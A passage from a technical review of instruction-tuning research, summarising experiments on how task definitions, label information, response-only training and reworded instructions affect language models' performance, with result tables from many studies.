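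LLaMA lost about three points of Rouge-L when it was trained and tested with simplified definitions. Alpaca, which received no further training, lost 9.6 points when the definitions were simplified only at test time. For most of the tasks Alpaca was tested on, the simplified definition is blank, so the model had only the input and one demonstration.

After training on the collection with simplified definitions, Alpaca scored only three points lower than the version trained with the original definitions. It had probably learned to get information from the demonstration that it would otherwise have taken from the definition. If so, a small loss in Kung and Peng's main experiment means that the demonstration could replace the definition in those prompts, and a model accustomed to varied requests may depend on the definition more.

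### What the prompts still contained

Kung and Peng measured what a definition adds to demonstrations, so their results do not show that instructions are unimportant. Every prompt in the main definition experiment contained two demonstrations, and the LLaMA and Alpaca prompts contained one. A demonstration shows the form of the answer and often most of the task. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, which used the same collection without demonstrations, replacing definitions with codes in both training and testing lowered Rouge-L by 23.8 points. Some of that loss came from removing the label space along with the description.

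The T0 experiment avoids this problem because T0's prompts have no demonstrations. However, its held-out tasks all have a fixed set of answers, and the simplified prompts listed those answers, so the result provides little evidence about tasks with free-text answers.

Inputs can also reveal the task, so a model gains less by learning to use the definition, as the information account predicts. Kung and Peng illustrate their method with an input that contains the sentence "Jack played basketball after school" and a question about how long he played. The task could be to answer the question, to name the type of time expression it asks about, or to say whether the sentence contains the answer. If the labels are listed as "Yes" and "No", it is almost certainly the last of these. The simplified definitions were meant to omit the task description, but a label list can convey much of it.

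FLAN's results show that an instruction may add little when the input is already clear. Instruction tuning improved on the pretrained model in only three of seven tasks that amount to finishing a sentence or paragraph. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the instructions being largely redundant for those tasks.

Another limitation is that Kung and Peng tested no models above 7 billion parameters. In FLAN's experiments, instruction tuning improved performance on held-out tasks at 68 and 137 billion parameters and reduced it at 8 billion and below. That threshold isn't universal, since the 770-million-parameter Tk-Instruct improved a great deal, but FLAN's results are a reason not to extend Kung and Peng's finding to much larger models. LLaMA's three-point loss would fit a pattern in which larger models benefit more from definitions, but the comparison is loose because LLaMA had one demonstration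 fewer.

Guessing does not explain everything the models learned, either. Exact match kept rising above the random baseline as the training data grew. On the mostly free-text tasks, Rouge-L rose from 17.6 for the untuned model to 42.16 with only ten training instances per task, which a model cannot achieve by choosing from a list of labels. Some of this gain may come from learning the usual length and style of the answers.

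*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites Kung and Peng among the evidence that fine-tuning mostly brings out abilities a model already has. Their results are compatible with this view but do not test it. Kung and Peng note that pretrained models may already understand instructions to some degree, but say they did not study this.

### Training on responses alone

Response tuning is a more direct test, because training on responses alone leaves no inputs or demonstrations that could reveal the task. The loss for one example changes from

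$$-\log p_\theta(\text{response}\mid\text{instruction}) \quad\text{to}\quad -\log p_\theta(\text{response})$$

In testing, the model receives the instruction as usual.

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, John Hewitt and colleagues at Stanford trained Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B on only the 1,030 responses in LIMA, a small, carefully selected dataset. They compared each with the same model trained on complete instruction–response pairs. A language model judged which answer was better on AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests, with a correction for answer length. Two equally good models would each win 50 per cent of the time.

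| Model | Win rate of the pretrained model | Win rate after response tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.4% | 43.3% |
| OLMo-7B | 4.7% | 43.7% |

Hewitt and colleagues tested whether the training data might still have contained clues to the missing instructions in two ways. The text around each response included a tag marking it as the assistant's. When meaningless letters replaced the tags, Llama's win rate was still 41.8 per cent. Some responses also begin by restating the request, as in "Here are some common concerns about using tree planting projects". GPT-4 found 99 of these and rewrote them without the restatement. OLMo's win rate was then 43.3 per cent, although it varied more between training runs.

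They also tested whether the pretrained models already connected instructions with suitable responses. Using pairs of examples from the Alpaca dataset, they compared the probability of an instruction's own response with that of a good response to another instruction. Pretrained Llama gave the right response the higher probability in 80.4 per cent of cases, and instruction-tuned Llama in 77.4 per cent. For OLMo the figures were 74.5 and 74.3 per cent. The pretrained models could therefore match responses to requests as well as the tuned ones. They rarely answered properly, probably because they gave even higher probability to text that was not a response, such as another request in the same style. Response tuning makes responses in general more probable, and the right one usually already ranks above the others.

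Seokhyun An and colleagues found much the same in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, where they trained four newer models on only the responses from three datasets. Three students rated answers to 805 instructions. They judged 82 to 97 per cent of the response-tuned models' answers acceptable, depending on the model and dataset, compared with 86 to 99 per cent for models trained on instruction-response pairs and 1 to 6 per cent for the pretrained models. The gap between the two kinds of training was somewhat smaller in the larger of two Gemma models. Averaged over the datasets, response tuning won 37.6 per cent of comparisons with training on pairs at 2 billion parameters and 40 per cent at 9 billion.

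An and colleagues also put responses in the prompt instead of training on them. They started with a prompt containing four instruction–response pairs and deleted the instructions. Two pretrained models then answered about as well as they had with the full pairs. The prompt still contained some instruction, because it opened with a general explanation that users ask questions and the assistant answers them.

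### What the missing instructions would have added

Response-tuned models fall further behind instruction-tuned models when a request has several exact requirements. An and colleagues measured this with InFoBench, which splits each of 500 instructions into separate requirements and counts how many a response meets. The models in the table were trained on Alpaca.

| Model | Pretrained | Responses only | Instruction–response pairs |
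|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.28 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.34 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.68 |

Training on responses alone produced 80 to 90 per cent of the improvement in each model. The remaining improvement was in details that users may care about. For example, one request was for physics questions, each followed by bracketed keywords separated by semicolons. The response-tuned Llama wrote reasonable questions but put the keywords first and used commas, while the model trained on instruction-response pairs got the format right.

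Refusing dangerous requests is a harder test, because the model has to decide from the instruction whether to refuse. An and colleagues mixed 500 refusals into 1,000 ordinary Alpaca responses, again with no instructions. Gemma-2-9B then refused 88 per cent of unsafe requests on average, compared with 92 per cent after training on instruction-response pairs. The gap was much larger for the other three models, at 62 against 91 per cent for Llama, 49 against 89 for Mistral, and 45 against 90 for the small Gemma. Many of the refusals also named what they were refusing, such as instructions for committing a crime, which revealed part of the missing request. Models can sometimes work out when to refuse without being shown, but pairing helped most of these models a great deal.

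### Abilities present before instruction tuning

Hewitt and colleagues also showed that a representative set of responses is unnecessary. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on one narrow task at a time and tested it on general requests. A model trained only on school mathematics problems won 23.7 per cent of comparisons with the instruction-tuned model. The figures were 22.9 per cent for poems, 16.9 for short Python programs and 14.6 for recipes, all far above the pretrained model's 2.4. Only training on chess games failed to help. The model trained on them won 2.1 per cent of comparisons and answered almost every request with a chess game.

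Training on a single task doesn't require a model to identify which task the user wants. Yet when asked how American states got their names, the recipe model began with a hyphen, as its training recipes did, and then gave a fairly coherent answer. Fine-tuning had largely preserved the model's existing ability to match responses to requests.

Three handwritten rules had a similar effect with no training at all. At each step, Hewitt and colleagues multiplied the pretrained model's probability for each possible next token by a second probability derived from the rules:

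$$p(w\mid x)=\frac{p_{\text{base}}(w\mid x)\,p_{\text{rules}}(w\mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

Here w is the next token, x is the text so far, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The rules made the response more likely to end as it grew longer, penalised tokens it had already used, and raised or lowered the scores of 15 fixed tokens. Llama's win rate rose from 2.4 to 24.4 per cent, and dropping any one rule reduced it to between 10.4 and 16.3 per cent. None of the rules depends on what the user asked, so any connection between the answer and the request had to come from the pretrained model. The answers were often mediocre, and the win rate was well below the 43.3 per cent from response tuning.

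These findings support the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gains nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that later tuning teaches it which style and format to use. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) notes that supporters have relied on different kinds of evidence, such as training on few examples, changing few parameters, or changing only the prompt. Critics reply that many tasks need a lot of further training before performance levels off. The response-tuning results bear on the narrower claim that pretrained models can already relate requests to responses, and they do not show that tuning never adds new abilities.

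*Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) provides similar evidence from a different kind of test. It compared how well pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 2 keep track of things in a story. Instruction tuning raised scores on open-ended questions by up to 52.4 points. It did not consistently improve scores on an implicit test of the same ability, and the smallest model's score fell from 88.5 to 78.0 per cent.

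Pretraining data may already include instructions with answers, which complicates these experiments. Hewitt and colleagues used OLMo partly because its developers had not deliberately included instruction data, and An and colleagues repeated their main test on an OLMo model for the same reason. Newer pretrained models may be less suitable. *FineInstructions* (2026) describes a method for converting ordinary pretraining documents into instruction–answer pairs, about three per document, and a pretraining set of roughly 300 billion tokens made this way.

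*From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) reports that pretrained Qwen-2.5 models already follow instructions, while pretrained Gemma-2 models do not. But when An and colleagues trained Gemma-2 on responses alone, its answers became mostly acceptable. A pretrained model's failure to answer is therefore weak evidence that it cannot understand the request.

The response-tuning results suggest that a model can tolerate many missing or uninformative instructions in its fine-tuning data. They cannot show how much harm wrong instructions do, because the training data contained no instructions.

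## Which parts of a task definition models use

A task definition combines several kinds of information, and a model may depend on one kind while ignoring the others. In *Did You Read the Instructions?*, Yin, Vig and colleagues (2023) examined which kinds matter in the definitions from Super-NaturalInstructions. They found that models depend heavily on information about the output, especially the labels, and much less on the rest. (Fan Yin, the lead author, is not the Yin of the 2019 meta-learning paper.)

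### Eight types of content

Three of the researchers marked each sentence, or part of a sentence, in all 876 English definitions as one of eight types. On 150 definitions that all three marked, their agreement measured by Fleiss' kappa was 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Input content | You will be given two pieces of text |
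| Additional input content | One of them is simpler |
| Action content | Generate a short title |
| Input mention | "for the document", inside a description of the action |
| Output content | A short title |
| Additional output content | The title should convey the main idea |
| Label list | Answer with "a", "b", "c" or "d" |
| Label definition | "Text one" if the first sentence is simpler |

For each test, Yin and colleagues deleted one or more types of content from every definition, retrained the model, and tested it on definitions with the same deletions. They set aside 76 of the 757 training tasks for testing, scored 100 examples of each by Rouge-L, and averaged the results of three training runs. As in Kung and Peng's main experiment, every prompt also contained two demonstrations, even when the entire definition had been deleted.

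### Results for the 3-billion-parameter model

The table gives the results for T5-XL, the largest of their three models. The second column shows how much of the definitions' text remained.

| Definition | Text kept | All tasks | Classification | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 100% | 53.63 | 70.82 | 41.17 |
| None | 0% | 44.26 | 55.64 | 35.99 |
| Words shuffled | 100% | 48.57 | 64.10 | 37.26 |
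| Metadata with label list | – | 53.21 | 73.43 | 39.24 |
| No additional details | 56% | 52.16 | 66.70 | 40.60 |
| No input description | 67% | 51.61 | 64.94 | 41.92 |
| No label list | 92% | 46.34 | 60.45 | 36.09 |
| No label definitions | 89% | 47.25 | 61.28 | 37.04 |
| No label information | 80% | 43.85 | 55.30 | 35.53 |

Label information makes up a fifth of the definition text, and the model did no better without it than with no definition at all. The additional details about inputs and outputs make up 44 per cent, but removing them lowered performance by only 1.5 points.

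Yin and colleagues conclude that input descriptions are unnecessary, but the overall average supports this better than the scores for each type of task do. Without input descriptions, the model improved slightly on generation tasks but lost almost six points on classification tasks.

Deleting label information also lowered the score on generation tasks by 5.6 points, even though those tasks have no labels and their definitions were unchanged. Yin and colleagues do not explain the drop. One possibility, suggested by the information account, is that if definitions are useful in training mainly because of their label information, a model trained without it would learn to make little use of definitions. It would then do about as well on generation tasks as a model with no definitions, and the two scores are close, at 35.53 and 35.99.

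Definitions with their words shuffled gave about half the improvement that full definitions gave over no definition. The share was 56 per cent on classification tasks and 25 per cent on generation tasks. Label names remain in the shuffled text, which probably explains much of the difference.

The metadata version replaced each definition with four fields: the task's category, the type of reasoning, the subject area and the label list. For generation tasks, the last field was "generate free text". Models given these fields did nearly as well overall as models given the full definitions, and better on classification. This suggests that a few consistent fields can replace a paragraph of prose for tasks of this kind. It does not show that a list of labels is enough, because a category such as "Fact Verification" also briefly describes the task.

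### Familiar and unfamiliar labels

A label list gives the permitted answers, and a label definition explains when to use each one. Yin and colleagues divided the classification tasks by whether each task's set of labels had also appeared in training.

| Labels | Change without the label list | Change without label definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | +0.12 | −13.21 |
| Not seen in training | −15.85 | −6.09 |

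If the labels are new, the model needs the list of labels to produce them. Two demonstrations can show at most two labels, so they cannot fully replace a list of five. The model already tends to produce familiar labels, but the same word may have meant something else in training. "Yes" can mean that a sentence answers a question, that a verb is negated or that an event is plausible, so the definition has to specify which meaning applies.

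The part of this finding about answer format also holds for some newer models. *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) tested audio-language models, which take sound as well as text, with and without explicit format instructions. Even with demonstrations in the prompt, removing these instructions reduced the share of correctly formatted answers by 7 to 29 percentage points. Task performance did not change systematically, because the prompts still described the task.

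### Compressing a definition

The retraining tests removed the same types of content from every definition. Yin and colleagues also searched each definition separately for text it could lose. Their method, Syntax-guided Task Definition Compression, starts with a model already trained on full definitions and proceeds as follows:

1. Parse the definition into a tree that divides it into sentences, clauses, phrases and words.
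2. Measure the model's Rouge-L with the full definition on 100 labelled examples of the task.
3. Starting with the largest units, delete one and measure again.
4. If the score is at least as high as with the full definition, make the deletion permanent. Otherwise, restore the text and later try deleting smaller parts of it.
5. After trying the smallest units, test the shortened definition on another 100 examples of the same task.

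| Model | Text kept | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART-Large | 52% | 40.7 | 41.9 |
| T5-Large | 34% | 47.7 | 49.3 |
| T5-XL | 41% | 50.3 | 53.1 |

The method kept 80 per cent of the label definitions and 66 per cent of the output content, but only about a third of the input content. It often removed the main verb of the task. It could also shorten a label list without lowering performance, apparently because the model inferred the missing labels. Most of the shortened definitions were ungrammatical fragments.

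The search uses correct answers from the task it will be tested on, which aren't available in a zero-shot setting, so the rise from 50.3 to 53.1 isn't a zero-shot gain. The second set of examples helps avoid choosing deletions that suit only the first 100, but both sets come from the same task. A fairer comparison would give the same 100 labelled examples to other methods, such as choosing better demonstrations or fine-tuning.

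The size of the gain from compression is also uncertain. In the retraining tests, T5-XL scored 53.63 with full definitions on the same set of tasks, more than three points above the score before compression here. The two scores for full definitions therefore differ by more than the gain.

Later work has found that other kinds of prompt can lose much of their text too. *Evolving Prompts In-Context* (2025) reports that pruning prompts made of demonstrations until they no longer read as natural text can improve performance. In *DiffuMask*, Zheng, Singh and colleagues (2026) shortened prompts containing demonstrations and worked reasoning by up to 80 per cent while maintaining or improving accuracy, including when they used the shortened prompts with a different model.

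### Input, action and output fields

Yin and colleagues suspected that models missed information in the definitions because many contributors had written them in different styles. They therefore rewrote every definition as three fields: the task's input, the required action and the output. For classification tasks, the output field holds the labels and their definitions. A parser extracted the key phrases, and the researchers corrected its mistakes. Other projects use a language model for this kind of rewriting.

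They also added a short training stage, which they call meta-tuning, before instruction tuning. The model sees two demonstrations of a training task and the name of one field, and learns to write that field. Each task provides three training examples, one per field. This stage is meant to familiarise the model with the style of the definitions before it has to use them. The demonstrations are the same ones that instruction tuning uses, so meta-tuning adds no new solved examples.

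The next table gives Rouge-L on the 119 official test tasks.

| Model | Full definitions | Fields | Fields and meta-tuning | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-Large | 40.70 | 43.76 | 44.89 | 4.19 |
| T5-Large | 47.50 | 50.84 | 51.46 | 3.96 |
| T5-XL | 54.08 | 55.58 | 56.12 | 2.04 |

Unlike compression, this method needs no answers from the test tasks beyond the usual demonstrations, so its gains are better evidence of transfer to new tasks. Most of the improvement came from the fields, but they made the definitions both shorter and more uniform, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

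### One definition, two procedures

One task in the collection asks whether a verb is negated. In paraphrase, its definition reads:

> You will get a context and a verb on separate lines, and must say whether the verb is a negation. A verb is a negation if the event will not exist, will not happen or has no effect. Answer Yes if the verb is a negation and No if it is not.

Suppose a trained model scores 70 with this definition. The scores below are invented to show how the compression procedure makes its choices.

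| Text deleted | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 61 | Restore |
| Second sentence | 70 | Delete |
| Third sentence | 48 | Restore |
| "You will get a context and a verb on separate lines" | 71 | Delete |
| "and must say whether the verb is a negation" | 63 | Restore |
| "and No if it is not" | 70 | Delete |

The remaining text is "and must say whether the verb is a negation. Answer Yes if the verb is a negation". The procedure has deleted the second label because the model can infer that the alternative to "Yes" is "No". It would then try deleting smaller pieces.

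The real version with fields, again in paraphrase, is:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Task input | A context and a verb on separate lines |
| Task action | Say whether the verb is a negation |
| Task output | Yes, No; Yes if the verb is a negation and No if not |

This version keeps both labels and is easier to read than the compressed one, but it leaves out the sentence explaining what counts as a negation, which a human annotator would need for difficult cases. The average gain from the fields therefore doesn't mean the rewriting preserved everything important in each definition.

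### What changes with scale

The largest model gained the most from definitions. The table shows how much each model's overall score changed when Yin and colleagues removed or shuffled part of the text.

| Change to the definitions | BART-Large (400 million) | T5-Large (770 million) | T5-XL (3 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove everything | −1.54 | −3.99 | −9.37 |
| Shuffle the words | −0.44 | −2.30 | −5.06 |
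| Remove label definitions | −2.13 | −0.69 | −6.38 |
| Remove additional details | −0.36 | +0.49 | −1.47 |
| Remove input descriptions | −0.42 | +2.46 | −2.02 |

The two T5 models show the effect of size more clearly than a comparison with BART, which was also pretrained differently. Removing the label definitions lowered performance by less than a point at 770 million parameters and by more than six points at 3 billion. Kung and Peng used a model of the smaller size when they found that bare label lists worked almost as well as full definitions, so the two studies may disagree about label definitions largely because they tested models of different sizes.

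The gain from rewriting definitions as fields instead falls with model size, from 3.3 points for T5-Large to 1.5 for T5-XL. Larger models may be better at finding the relevant information in ordinary prose, which would explain both trends. But the trends come from only two sizes of T5, so they are weak evidence about models with 70 billion parameters or more.

### Label definitions in newer models

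Recent studies mostly change the instruction only at test time. They find that the value of a definition depends on how much the model has already learned about the category.

In *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025) tested four models on general and specialised classification. They scored answers by the Matthews correlation, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Adding expert definitions to the prompt lowered GPT-4's score on entailment from 0.86 to 0.80, but raised it from 0.41 to 0.46 on posts about mental health and from 0.33 to 0.36 on hate speech. There were exceptions to this pattern, such as Llama-3's score on the mental health posts, which fell from 0.29 to 0.16.

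Definitions are also more useful when the distinctions between categories are fine. In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, He, Brandt and colleagues (2026) asked four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to classify political events in news reports. They scored the models by macro-F1, which combines precision and recall into a score from 0 to 1 for each category and then averages those scores.

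| Information in the prompt | 2 categories | 15 categories |
|---|---|---|
| Label names | 0.893 | 0.457 |
| Names, definitions, examples and rules for difficult cases | 0.914 | 0.633 |

Short definitions alone raised the 15-category score to 0.574. The names "cooperation" and "conflict" are nearly self-explanatory, but category names don't show that a promised hunger strike counts as a threat and a completed one as a protest.

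A higher score with definitions doesn't prove that the model applies them. In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith (2024) removed parts of a political violence codebook from Mistral-7B's prompt. Most removals lowered the score, but in one comparison the model scored higher with only the label than with the label and its definition. Fine-tuning on human-coded examples then raised its weighted F1 from 0.53 to 0.82.

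Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, used the same datasets to test whether such training teaches a model to use the definitions. They moved each definition to a different label, so that the description of a riot might appear under "assassination". A model that follows the prompt should then label a riot "assassination". Mistral-7B followed the new definitions in 3 to 13 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset, and gave the original label in 21 to 56 per cent. On all three datasets, a 70-billion-parameter Llama, in a smaller test, also kept the original label more often than it followed the new definition.

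Fine-tuning made the models give the original label more often, by 5 to 29 points. It reliably increased their use of the new definitions in only one of six cases, by two points. The information account predicts this because each label always has the same definition in ordinary training data, so a model can learn what the label means and then stop using the definition.

The account also predicts that changing how labels and definitions are paired during training would help. Agrawal and Ganapathy (2026), in *Definition-Guided In-Context Learning for Zero-Shot Spoken Language Understanding*, did this with models that classify speech. For each training example, they either replaced the labels with arbitrary symbols or shuffled the real labels among the definitions. The table shows an 8-billion-parameter model's macro-F1 on held-out tasks with the usual labels and with the definitions reassigned.

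| Training | Usual labels | Reassigned definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction tuning | 0.772 | 0.165 |
| Arbitrary symbols for each example | 0.766 | 0.522 |
| Shuffled labels for each example | 0.780 | 0.784 |

The pairing had to change repeatedly for the method to work. On held-out tasks with symbols as labels, a model trained with one fixed set of symbols scored 0.426, slightly below the 0.449 from ordinary instruction tuning, while a model trained with symbols that changed from example to example scored 0.663. The held-out tasks were fairly similar to the training tasks, with banking requests and emotional speech in both, so the method still needs testing on less familiar material. But the result shows that a model may fail to use label definitions because of how its training data is structured rather than because of a limit on its ability.

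### Requirements in open-ended requests

A request for a travel plan may contain many requirements about content, style and format instead of a list of labels. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected 60 such requirements, 20 each for explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. Each prompt stated 10 of the 20 requirements for its task, and automatic checks measured how often three models' answers met the stated and unstated ones.

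Leaving a requirement out of the instructions reduced how often answers met it by an average of 22.6 percentage points, and by as much as 93.1. In 41.1 per cent of cases, however, the model still met the unstated requirement at least 98 per cent of the time. This happened in 70.7 per cent of cases for requirements about format, but in only 22.9 per cent for requirements that apply under certain conditions, such as a warning about the weather.

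This seems to reverse the result for task definitions, where models most needed information about the form of the answer. The difference is how predictable that form is. Many users want an answer that opens with a summary, and models learn to provide one by default. A classification task's labels are often arbitrary, so a model can't supply them by default.

A prompt still has to specify an unusual format, and models often get it wrong even then. In *ComplexIF* (2026), a test of conversations with many constraints, 14 models met only 37.5 per cent of individual constraints on average, and they met requirements about meaning far more often than those about format. *LIFT* (2026) reports that in long documents, leading models, including GPT-5.5, nearly always followed instructions about document structure and the number of emojis, but varied more on lists, tables, code snippets and capital letters.

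*Counterfactual Constraint-Conditioned On-Policy Distillation for Multi-Constraint Instruction Following* (2026) measures the influence of each constraint by removing one at a time and calculating how the probability of each token in a given response changes. In one example, removing a request for a postscript had its largest effect on the tokens where the postscript began. The method can therefore show which words a constraint affects, even when the request contains several others.

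Adding more requirements can also make each one less effective. Yang and colleagues found that models met a requirement 98.7 per cent of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 requirements, the average fell to 85.0 per cent for GPT-4o and 79.7 per cent for the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3. Some requirements conflicted, but models met others less often even without any obvious conflict. *LIFT* found a similar difference between stronger and weaker models. Constraints elsewhere in a document had little effect on frontier models and more on smaller ones.

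Yang and colleagues then searched for the best subset of requirements to state, leaving the model to meet the others by default. For Llama-3.3, this shortened the prompts by 41 to 45 per cent and improved the average rate of meeting all 20 requirements by 3.8 per cent. As with the compressed definitions, the search used feedback from the task, and the best subset may change with the model. After a model update, performance was almost twice as likely to fall by more than 20 per cent on unstated requirements as on stated ones.

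## Tests that reword the instruction after training

Researchers can also test the effect of wording by changing only the instructions they give an already trained model, as Kung and Peng did when they simplified Alpaca's definitions. Such tests measure how much the trained model depends on wording, not what it would have learned from better instructions.

### New phrasings for trained models

Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023), in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, compared instructions that a model had seen in training with equally valid new ones. Thirty-six graduate students in language processing wrote 319 new instructions. For each task, twelve of them wrote the instruction they would use themselves. The familiar instructions came from the models' training collections and were general enough to fit any task of the same type, such as "Pick one category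 for the following text."

Sun and colleagues tested the models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and on 14 tasks from BIG-bench, a large collaborative benchmark. They used rank classification, so the losses cannot be due to models failing to produce a valid label. The table shows how many points of accuracy each model lost or gained with the new instructions. T0++ is a version of T0 trained on more datasets.

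| Model | MMLU | Question answering | Two-label classification | Classification with more labels | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-3B | −0.6 | −3.0 | −5.5 | −3.5 | −3.1 |
| Flan-T5-11B | −0.5 | −3.4 | −2.0 | −2.8 | −2.2 |
| Alpaca-7B | −2.2 | −3.3 | −1.4 | −15.7 | −5.6 |
| Alpaca-13B | −0.9 | −2.2 | −3.8 | −14.0 | −5.2 |
| T0++ (11B) | +0.2 | +0.7 | −11.4 | −0.6 | −2.8 |

Sun and colleagues put the average loss at over five points, but the losses in the last column average 3.8. The losses were largest on classification, and a few datasets account for much of the total. Alpaca-7B fell from 51.4 to 18.1 per cent on VitaminC, a fact-checking dataset, and gained slightly on the only other dataset in its column. T0++ fell from 99.6 to 60.9 per cent on WinoWhy, which concerns the reasons for reading a pronoun a particular way. Without those two datasets, the average loss would be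 about 1.3 points for Alpaca-7B and 0.5 for T0++.

Scores also varied widely across the new phrasings. On a task about describing computer code, Flan-T5-11B averaged 83.6 per cent with familiar instructions (standard deviation 1.7 points) and 72.9 per cent with new ones (standard deviation 22.2 points). A user who writes one reasonable instruction might therefore see almost no loss or a very large one.

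A later version of *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models* reports that the average drop in performance was statistically significant for every model except T0++. It also adds tasks with free-text answers. On news summaries from CNN and the Daily Mail, new instructions lowered Flan-T5-3B's ROUGE-2 score, which counts shared word pairs, from 41.5 to 32.3. On XSum, another set of news summaries, the score fell by only 0.4.

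The students wrote their instructions for particular tasks, whereas the familiar instructions were general. Some of the loss may therefore come from how the students described the tasks rather than from unfamiliarity.

### Model size and distance from training

Sun and colleagues repeated the comparison with five sizes of Flan-T5, from 80 million to 11 billion parameters. Larger models scored higher with both kinds of instruction, but the gap between the two did not reliably shrink. On a task where the model identifies the language of a sentence, the gap grew from 2.4 to 7.3 points.

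Part of the reason is that weak models already score close to chance. The smallest Flan-T5 scored 29.4 per cent on MMLU, where guessing gives 25, so no rewording could lower its score by much. On the language task, new instructions lowered each model's score by roughly a fifth to a quarter, whatever its size. Sun and colleagues tested no models above 13 billion parameters and left open whether much larger ones would be more robust.

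They also measured how far the model's internal representation of each prompt was from that of the nearest familiar instruction. The representation was the vector of activations in the second-to-last layer as the model produced its first token. For Flan-T5-11B, the average distance was 19.8 on MMLU, where accuracy fell by 0.5 points, and 37.9 on the BIG-bench questions, where it fell by 3.4. Across individual datasets, the relationship was weak (p = 0.08).

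This suggested a remedy, which was to train the model to respond in the same way to equivalent instructions. GPT-4 paraphrased about a thousand instructions from each training collection. Sun and colleagues then froze the model's weights and placed a soft prompt before the input. A soft prompt is a set of trainable vectors that occupy the place of words but need not correspond to any. Training adjusted only these vectors, to reduce

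$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i\neq r}\sum_j \mathrm{KL}\left(\hat{y}_i^{(j)}\,\|\,\hat{y}_r^{(j)}\right)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the correct response. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Within a group of N equivalent instructions, it compares the model's predictions for token j under each paraphrase i with those under the reference instruction r. The weight λ was 0.8, so training mainly pushed the model to make the same predictions for each wording.

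Accuracy on BIG-bench with new instructions rose from 51.9 to 53.7 per cent for Flan-T5-3B and from 42.9 to 46.6 per cent for Alpaca-7B, while accuracy with familiar instructions hardly changed. The gap between familiar and new instructions therefore fell from 4.2 to 2.2 points for Flan-T5 and from 4.7 to 1.3 for Alpaca. A soft prompt trained on the same paraphrases without the KL term gained at most 0.2 points, so the paraphrases alone were not enough. The explanation based on distance is less certain, because accuracy on the BIG-bench questions improved slightly even though the distance grew.

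### Damaged definitions

Students' paraphrases keep an instruction's meaning. In *Robustness of Learning from Task Instructions*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) also tested instructions that lose some or all of their meaning. They trained T5 on the intact definitions of Super-NaturalInstructions, then deleted, replaced or shuffled words in the definitions of the test tasks. In the harshest condition, they gave each test task the definition of another task chosen at random.

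The table averages the 3-billion-parameter model's exact match over five categories: answerability, cause and effect, dialogue acts, word analogies and entailment.

| Test definition | No demonstrations | Two demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.6 | 53.4 |
| Sentences shuffled | 39.1 | 52.3 |
| Five to ten words replaced | 36.5 | 51.0 |
| Five to ten words deleted | 34.7 | 51.9 |
| Common words such as "the" deleted | 31.4 | 51.4 |
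| All words shuffled | 11.0 | 49.5 |
| Another task's definition | 2.2 | 39.9 |

Without demonstrations, the model could handle reordered sentences but not reordered words. With two demonstrations, even complete shuffling lowered its score by only about four points. Yin and colleagues' retrained T5-XL lost a similar amount with shuffled definitions, and its prompts also contained two demonstrations. Its apparent tolerance may therefore come more from the demonstrations than from training on shuffled text.

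Gu and colleagues conclude that a wrong definition with demonstrations usually beats a correct definition without them. This held in only half of the exact-match categories. The wrong definition with demonstrations scored much higher on word analogies (38.2 against 19.7) but much lower on entailment (28.3 against 40.1).

In some categories, the 11-billion-parameter model depended more on definitions than the smaller model did. With demonstrations in the prompt, a wrong definition lowered its score on answerability from 68.0 to 43.7, while the smaller model's score fell from 63.6 to 53.3. This agrees with the retraining results, in which definitions contributed more in larger T5 models.

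Gu and colleagues also had three graduate students rewrite the definitions of 23 tasks, and two checkers approved each new version. Most category averages moved by less than three points, though the smaller model gained 7.9 points on entailment and lost 5.4 on dialogue acts. Every prompt in this test included demonstrations, so the result does not conflict with the losses that Sun and colleagues found with zero-shot prompts.

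Short prompts without demonstrations were much harder. Gu and colleagues gave the same models prompts averaging about 11 words, from a separate collection of 24 tasks. The smaller model turned singular nouns into plurals correctly 0.8 per cent of the time, and the larger one 55.0 per cent. Many of these tasks were unlike anything in training, so the brevity of the prompts is only one possible cause of the lower scores. Models also did better with the verbs "write" and "extract" than with "output" and "list", which can be nouns as well as verbs.

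### Misleading questions that still work

Webson and Pavlick found in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?* that T0++ still performed well on entailment with some instructions for the wrong task. With no demonstrations, it scored 78 per cent both when the template asked "Are we justified in saying" followed by the second sentence and when it placed "Is that grammatically correct?" between the two sentences. A model that judged grammar would have scored 52.7 per cent, because all the sentences were grammatical. T0++ scored 72 per cent when an irrelevant remark about Middle English inflections replaced the instruction.

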